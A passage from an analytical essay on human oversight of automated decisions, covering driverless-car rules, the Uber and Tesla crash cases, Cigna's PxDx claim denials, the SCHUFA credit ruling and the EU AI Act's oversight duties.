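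California holds the manufacturer accountable. Since 1 July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", to which the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars drive. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV used this power on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo from the state's freeways, and that the company then stopped using freeways in all its markets. The ban followed the Burlingame incident and another in which a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Losing the freeways is a far heavier penalty for Waymo than a ticket, and the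 DMV did not have to establish which person or program had made the mistake.

California also regulates the remote staff. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced licence and training standards for them and a requirement that companies answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The rules distinguish a remote assistant, who gives advice, from a remote driver, who drives the car, so an assistant whose one-word answer sends a car past a school bus is not its driver. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department aligned both definitions with an industry standard after companies objected to its draft.

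Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, divides responsibility between two roles. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle carries passengers with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must also ensure that a person or system detects and responds to problems during the journey. One company can hold both roles. A person in the driver's seat is in a different legal position, and the Uber and Tesla cases in the next section show how harshly American courts can treat such a person.

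Under the British scheme, after an incident like the one in Austin, the authorised entity would have to explain to the regulator why the car acted on a single "No", and the operator would have to explain why its assistant gave that answer. The duty to detect problems may also require more than Waymo's present arrangement, in which staff wait for the car to ask. Automatic monitoring might satisfy that duty, but assistants who see only the cars that send questions probably would not.

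## Uber and Tesla crashes: drivers held responsible for watching automation

In two earlier crashes, in Arizona in 2018 and Florida in 2019, the drivers were supposed to watch the road the whole time, unlike Waymo's remote staff, who see a street only when a car sends them a question. Both drivers were on the loop, because the car kept going if they did nothing. They were looking elsewhere, and each crash killed someone outside the car. The Arizona driver was convicted of a crime, while her employer, Uber, faced no charges. In Florida, a jury put most of the fault on the driver but ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

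### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crossing. A Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the software, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software and Vasquez did:

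| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown object, assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object partly in the car's lane, plans to steer round it | Looking down |
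| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency, holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but did not correctly predict her path. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It was also not designed to account for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

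Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on another phone. If so, her employer's messages were distracting her, even though Uber banned operators from using phones.

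### The brakes that Uber delayed or switched off

Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked hard only if this could still prevent a collision. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

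By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 miles an hour. The hardest braking that the road allowed, applied instantly, could have stopped it in about 21 metres. Uber limited the software to about three-quarters of that force, and even if that had been applied instantly, the car would have hit her at about 18 miles an hour. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which would have raised the impact speed to 30 miles an hour or more. The software had to predict her path sooner. Uber later calculated that a version from September 2018 would have done so and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

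The Volvo also came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but the British testing organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed down a lot. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had solved both technical problems and left Volvo's braking on.

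Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. Uber then had the driver record them on a tablet and used the freed staff to run more cars. A second employee might have seen Herzberg, and would probably have objected to the driver playing a television show.

### Different outcomes for the operator and the company

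The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was 74 metres away and in plain view under the street lights. The NTSB estimated that the operator then had 1.9 seconds to start braking. That estimate seems cautious, because the car needed only about 21 metres to stop, which would have given the operator closer to 2.7 seconds.

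The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

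Prosecutors considered the company and the operator separately. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. The county attorney there, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She returned the case to the first office and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see. Uber ended its testing in Arizona and settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019), so no court decided the company's share of the fault.

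In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

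### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee, a private motorist, was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

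Autopilot combined collision warnings, steering that keeps the car in its lane and cruise control that adapts to traffic, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). The driver had to do the rest, including watching for junctions and for anything the system missed. Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

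In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the loss, as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These amounts are already Tesla's share of a total of about $129 million:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

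The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total Tesla owes to $242.6 million. McGee's larger share of the fault did not reduce the punitive damages, because they punish a defendant's own conduct.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists it as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that are not industry standard.

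The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment and that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The jury's finding doesn't settle how badly Tesla behaved, because a company can cause a third of a loss through reckless conduct or most of it through an honest mistake.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. Without punitive damages, Tesla would owe $42.6 million, less than the $60 million settlement it rejected, according to Electrek (2026).

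### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to accidents in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology, because it appears sound and the operator appears to be at fault. It can happen without anyone intending it.

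One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators mistakenly shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But other people had made that mistake very easy to make. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and a tank that stayed full misled the operators. The managers had also put up with a recurring blockage for weeks rather than shut the reactor down.

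Elish (2016) posted a first version of the paper two years before the Tempe crash, which followed much of the pattern she described. Within days, television stations were repeating the video of Vasquez glancing down, and Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that charges against the driver were possible. The NTSB published its first account of the software failures two months later. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time those accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months on the causes, and the press blamed the computer.

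Her term only partly fits Vasquez. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake. She had no control over the Volvo's disabled automatic braking, the one-second delay or the lack of a second operator. It is fair to blame her for not watching, but Uber also bears some responsibility for Herzberg's death because of decisions it made months earlier.

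The Florida verdict shows that the driver does not always take all the blame. The jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the fault, but it also heard evidence about Tesla, including Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, which Tesla thought were unfair to present. Elish writes about how people perceive blame, not about legal liability, so neither case strictly tests her theory. The two cases do suggest that a driver is more likely to take all the blame when no court examines the company's decisions in detail.

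### The case for blaming the driver

Both drivers had accepted a clear duty and ignored it. People are bad at watching machines that rarely fail, but that excuse is weaker for someone who chooses a distraction in advance. Vasquez's television show was already playing at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her inattention did not come from a long, dull drive. However, she had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving, so she had good reason to expect that nothing would happen.

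Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. Her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm, and an attentive operator would have had two seconds or more to respond. Expecting an instant response would be unreasonable if the alarm was her first warning, since it came 0.2 seconds before the impact. A stronger defence is that Uber knew its operators might not watch. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. During that period, it also started putting operators in the cars alone.

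A driver and a company may both be fully to blame for a death that each could have prevented. A jury's percentages have to add up to 100 because they divide a sum of money, but moral responsibility does not have to be divided this way. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and so would Volvo's standard automatic braking.

Criminal law makes it harder to share responsibility in this way. A conviction usually requires proof of what the accused knew, intended and was able to do. Prosecutors can establish this more easily for a driver on video than for a company in which several teams each made part of a decision. That may help explain why only Vasquez faced charges, though Polk did not give this reason in the letter.

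### Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control what it does, and blaming them for its behaviour would then be unfair. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines the resulting responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. This is almost the reverse of the moral crumple zone, but the two problems are connected. Elish argues that when nobody clearly answers for a system, the operator may end up absorbing the responsibility.

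Neither crash is a clear example of a responsibility gap. Uber's engineers probably could not have predicted that the software would label Herzberg a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, but they could predict that experimental software would mislabel some people. They also wrote the rules that discarded an object's earlier positions and delayed the brakes. Someone can therefore be held responsible for how the car handled a mistake, even if nobody could have foreseen the mistake itself.

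Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent such gaps through design. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to remain in control of decisions to kill. A person who can intervene does not necessarily have that control, because they may lack the information, the options or the mental capacity to respond. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

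- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** what the system does can be traced to at least one person in its design or operation who understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. The company knew that people cross roads away from crossings. It used motorised dummies to train operators for this, and the operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Yet Uber did not design the software to expect them. The car did respond to one human reason, the engineers' wish to avoid needless hard braking, but its design put that reason ahead of limiting harm to a person in the road.

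The tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez had at least three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge about the software as a factor, so the failure to watch can be traced to her. The braking rules and the decision to use one operator can be traced to engineers and managers. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency, and the company had no manager whose only job was to assess the safety of its road tests. Perhaps nobody understood how these weaknesses would combine. If so, the condition was not met, but that would hardly excuse the managers, who could have appointed someone to find out before they sent the cars onto public roads.

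Whether the Tesla met the tracking condition depends partly on whether McGee was pressing the accelerator, which is disputed. He presumably wanted to stop before hitting anyone, and a car that held its speed through the intersection did not respond to that reason. If his foot was overriding the cruise control, the car was carrying out his immediate command at the expense of what he really wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition requires more than carrying out commands, but a carmaker could reasonably reply that drivers also need to be able to overrule their cars.

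Tracing depends on what McGee understood. If he knew that Autopilot could not be trusted at an intersection, the outcome can be traced to him. If the product's name and Musk's claims had convinced him otherwise, it can be traced to the people at Tesla who knew the limits and chose how to describe the product. The jury's division of fault is compatible with both being partly true, though the jury was not deciding a philosophical question.

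### Whether monitoring the driver helps

Uber's car had a camera pointed at Vasquez, but she still looked away from the road. A camera can deter people only if they expect someone to check the recordings. Uber's supervisors rarely did, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

After the crash, Uber installed a system that immediately sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor if the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The supervisor then checks the video. Uber also brought back the second employee and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The NTSB's judgment that these changes begin to address the problem is an opinion about the design, not a measurement of whether drivers looked away less. Because Uber made several changes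 at once, even a clear improvement would not show how much the chime contributed.

Vasquez's last glance shows how much the timing of an alert matters. She looked down six seconds before the impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her three seconds to look up, understand what she saw and brake, which might have been enough. A chime after five seconds would have come at about the time she looked up anyway. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and only seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. A three-second limit would not have caught the other 16, although someone who keeps glancing at a screen is not really watching the road. A shorter limit would catch more of them, but it would also set off the chime when a driver checks a mirror or the tablet.

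Private cars have no second employee and no supervisor to read the reports, so the alert has to work by itself. At 62 miles an hour, McGee's car covered about 83 metres every three seconds. In 2017, after a fatal crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect when drivers were not paying attention and alert them. Most replied that they had plans or work under way. Eye-tracking is limited because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

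Monitoring also affects who is accountable for a crash. If Vasquez's supervisor had received a report each time she looked down for several seconds, Uber would have known within minutes that she was not doing her job. It would then have had to stop the car or explain why it had let her continue.

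## Health insurance and credit decisions: when a person's signature counts as a decision

A doctor's signature looks the same whether or not the doctor has read the file. In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had signed over 300,000 refusals to pay in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim after software had picked it out. Cigna and its customers are now arguing in court over whether those doctors decided anything, and the EU's highest court has considered a similar question about loans.

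### How PxDx works

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After a test or treatment, the patient's doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of those that make the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays and nobody looks at the claim. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed denials of these claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

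If no denial goes out unsigned, the director is in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, even if the signature is mechanical.

ProPublica's main example is Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. A RACmonitor commentator calls this a poor example in *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, but has little doubt that Cigna denies some claims it should pay.

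This case shows how far a patient may have to go before someone overturns a denial, though one case cannot show how often the list is wrong. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand on the first signature alone.

### What a doctor can do in 1.2 seconds

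The figure comes from internal Cigna documents that ProPublica and its reporting partner, The Capitol Forum, reviewed. One was a spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases each director had handled, and former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. ProPublica does not explain how the seconds were measured, and because the figure is an average, a few claims may have received proper attention.

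At an average of 1.2 seconds per denial, few claims could have received a review lasting several minutes. All 300,000 denials took 100 hours, and spending five minutes on each of only 1,200 of them, or 0.4 per cent, would have used up all of that time. One former doctor described an even faster pace of 50 claims in ten seconds.

At 250 words a minute, a person reads five words in 1.2 seconds and a short file of 1,000 words in four minutes. The table shows what different reading times would have required, assuming a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

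| Time per claim | Hours for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 | 8 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 | 63 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 156 |

According to the spreadsheet, the director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in those two months, about 3,000 per working day. Spending four minutes on each claim would have taken 25 doctors.

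Cigna had a financial reason not to hire them. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than the bill. In a 2014 proposal, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and it went on to add the test. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor involved, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, proper reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, so it would have been cheaper to keep paying for the test.

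### Cigna's reply

Cigna disputes most of this picture. In a July press release, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster and accused the media of misrepresenting it. According to The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, the system covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks automatically. The denials make up less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. The company says they come after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the bill with the right one. It also says most patients pay nothing extra because doctors in its network should not bill them for a denied service.

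These are good points about how much harm a wrong denial does, but they do not show that a doctor reviewed the claim. Cigna also says its directors review the claims whose codes don't match, which the former employees deny.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, even if it involves no AI. More importantly, if a mismatch is only a clerical problem, a clerk or a computer can return the bill for correction, but once the letter tells a patient that a test was medically unnecessary, someone has to be accountable for a medical judgement.

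### The lawsuit

Six customers have sued Cigna in California since 2023. According to their complaint, Cigna's policies promised that "a Medical Director" would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx to deny the claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In his view, a promise that a medical director will decide cannot mean that an algorithm decides and the director merely "pushes the button".

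California law also allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd found that the customers had adequately alleged a violation, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage, he had to assume that their allegations were true, so his ruling doesn't confirm the 1.2 seconds, and Cigna can still contest that figure.

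Drozd also dismissed the customers' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of them could not challenge PxDx because Cigna submitted evidence that it had not used the system on their claims, and they offered no evidence in reply. The other three could proceed with their claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and Courthouse News reported that some customers could also pursue claims under California's unfair competition law.

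One of those three dropped out in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, both sides reported in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the customers apply by 29 October to represent a wider class, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. Nobody will have ruled on what the doctors did until one of these cases reaches a judgment.

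### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, lists three conditions: there is a decision about an individual, automated processing alone produces it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's examples is the refusal of an online credit application.

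A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

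A bank could try to avoid all this by having an employee confirm each refusal. The SCHUFA case made that harder. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) describes how a woman identified as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA had given the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

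The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave OQ without an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the key finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The ruling did not ban credit scoring. SCHUFA could still rely on a German law that authorised it, but the referring court doubted that the existing law was good enough, because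 it regulated only the use of scores, not their production.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the banks made no difference because staff almost always followed the score. That is a fair reading, but the Court of Justice relied on the German court's account of the banks and did not examine how any loan officer worked. Drozd and the European judges both looked beyond the last person to handle the file, he to what a contract had promised and they to what normally happened after a low score.

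### Why a low override rate proves little

Like the 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, a low override rate can mean either good software or careless review. Imagine two insurers whose software each proposes 1,000 denials:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials among the 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Share that the reviewer catches | 100% | 5% |
| Denials that the reviewer overrules | 10 | 10 |
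| Wrong denials that reach patients | 0 | 190 |

Both reviewers overrule the software 1 per cent of the time, but A's reviewer has caught every mistake and B's has missed 190. A regulator who saw only the override rate could not tell them apart. Setting a minimum rate above 1 per cent would force A's reviewer to reverse some correct denials.

An insurer could use planted cases to test whether a director's signature reflects a real decision. It could take claims for care that independent doctors have judged necessary, mark them as proposed denials and mix them into the normal queue, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands. A separate team would have to stop the planted denials before any letter reached a patient. If a director signs 30 of them in a row without objecting, the director's true catch rate is very probably below 10 per cent. The test also needs denials known to be correct,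 to count how often the director objects wrongly.

The results could also be used to estimate how many denials the software gets wrong. If B's reviewer catches 5 per cent of the planted errors and overrules 10 real denials, there were probably about 10 / 0.05 = 200 wrong denials to find. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A bank could run the same test by giving loan officers sound applications with falsely low scores. If the officers refused nearly all of them, the score would in effect determine the decision.

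Appeals are a poor substitute because, when 5 per cent of patients appeal, those patients are unlikely to be typical. Some have unusually strong cases, and others have more time than most to pursue an appeal.

### What a real review needs

A low catch rate does not explain what went wrong. The two disputes suggest five things to check.

| Condition | How to check it | PxDx, according to ProPublica |
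|---|---|---|
| Time | Compare the time spent with the time needed to read the file | 1.2 seconds on average |
| Information | Log what the reviewer opened | No patient files |
| Competence | Compare the reviewer's training with the case | Doctors, but their fit with each case is unknown |
| Authority to disagree | See what happens to people who often overrule the software | Monthly scorecards on cases handled |
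| Record | Look for reasons specific to the case | An electronic signature on a batch |

Time is the easiest to measure and to fake, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A log of what the reviewer opened is harder to fake but doesn't prove that the reviewer understood it. The problem in OQ's case was too little information. A loan officer who sees only a low score cannot tell whether it reflects unpaid debts or a data error, however long he looks at it.

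A job description alone does not give reviewers authority; they also need to be able to disagree without falling behind. Cigna states that its directors have no incentive to deny claims, and this may be true of their pay. But a director who read every file would have cleared far fewer cases on the monthly scorecard than colleagues who did not.

The record should show why the reviewer agreed as well as why they disagreed, at least for a sample of cases. A Cigna medical officer told the court that each PxDx denial produces a letter with the billed services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. The letter shows the patient which rule the software applied, but not whether a doctor considered making an exception.

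### The case for automation

None of this requires a person to read every claim. If Cigna's 94 per cent also held in the two months that ProPublica examined, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims, and the software paid the other 4.7 million without human review. Spending four minutes on each of those would have taken over 300,000 hours and delayed payment to doctors. A mistaken payment costs Cigna or its client a few hundred dollars at most, so there is little reason to check every payment.

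Software also treats the same pair of codes the same way every time, which two tired doctors may not. But it repeats its mistakes too. If the entry for the nerve test left out a legitimate diagnosis, every patient with that diagnosis would get a denial. Cigna could, however, correct the entry once and search its records for everyone affected, which is much harder when the errors come from hundreds of separate human judgements.

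Muney argued that reviewing each denial by hand would add administrative expense, and that everyone gains when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care. The strongest version of his argument is that the medical judgement belongs in the list, and that a doctor who compares codes afterwards adds nothing. If so, the signature adds nothing either, and the directors could have used the 100 hours they reportedly spent on it to read 600 randomly chosen files for ten minutes each. If 10 per cent of those denials had turned out to be wrong, Cigna would have known the error rate for all 300,000 to within about 2.5 percentage points.

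Sampling would have improved the list, but it would not have given each patient the individual decision that the plans allegedly promised. An insurer that wants to rely on the list alone, where the law allows that, should say so in the policy and in the letter.

### California and the United Kingdom

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, added rules on software to the law that Drozd had applied. Software may help with a review, but only a licensed physician or a competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely only on data about groups. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer would probably not escape it by calling its system something else. Automatic approvals remain legal, which makes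 sense because a mistaken denial generally harms a patient more than a mistaken approval.

Many American employers pay for their workers' care themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to administer the plan. Federal law largely shields these plans from state insurance rules, which leaves a large gap in the law.

The United Kingdom regulates a much wider range of decisions but is more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". When judging this, a company must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their data. A lender may refuse a loan without such involvement if it informs the applicant and lets them respond, contest the refusal and have a person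 intervene. The law is much stricter for decisions that use health data.

Companies in both California and Britain therefore have an incentive to use nominal reviewers. In California the signature makes an unlawful denial look lawful, and in Britain it lets a company avoid the safeguards for automated decisions. Before the 2025 Act, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, wrote in guidance that reviewers must take an active part, weigh the recommendation against other information, and have the authority and competence to reject it. These criteria cover most of the table above. Neither California nor Britain sets a minimum review time, and there has been little enforcement so far to show how much review is enough. The British government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

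Regulators can check some of the conditions by reviewing case files, as Maine did in a case unrelated to PxDx. The Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Consent Agreement and Order* of April 2026 covers a sample of Cigna's decisions from the summer of 2023. In 17 of 67 first-level appeals about treatment, the reviewer was not a "clinical peer", which broadly means a practitioner from the same or a similar specialty. The examiners could establish this from the reviewers' qualifications, without judging how carefully they had read the files. Cigna accepted the findings, agreed to correct its procedures and paid $110,000 for these and many other violations, such as late letters. The payment was less than a twentieth of what Cigna had expected to save each year by adding the nerve test to its list.

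## The European Union's AI Act: a legal duty to design for human oversight

The EU's AI Act starts with the design of the system, whereas the rules in California and Britain concern how people review individual decisions. Companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them, and companies that use them must appoint people who are able to do so. Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them.

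### Which systems the duty covers

The Act defines high-risk systems in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting and credit scoring as examples. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet European safety law, such as medical devices. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act has no legal category for agents. How the Act treats an agent depends on what the agent does and whom it affects.

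| System | High-risk under the Act? | Oversight duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that screens job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that scores people's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that reads mammograms | Yes, if medical-device law requires an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless car | Yes in some cases, but vehicle law governs its design | Not under the Act |
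| Agent that writes code or pays invoices | Usually not | Not under the Act |

A company could therefore let the invoice agent pay every bill with no clerk watching, and it would not breach the Act's oversight rules.

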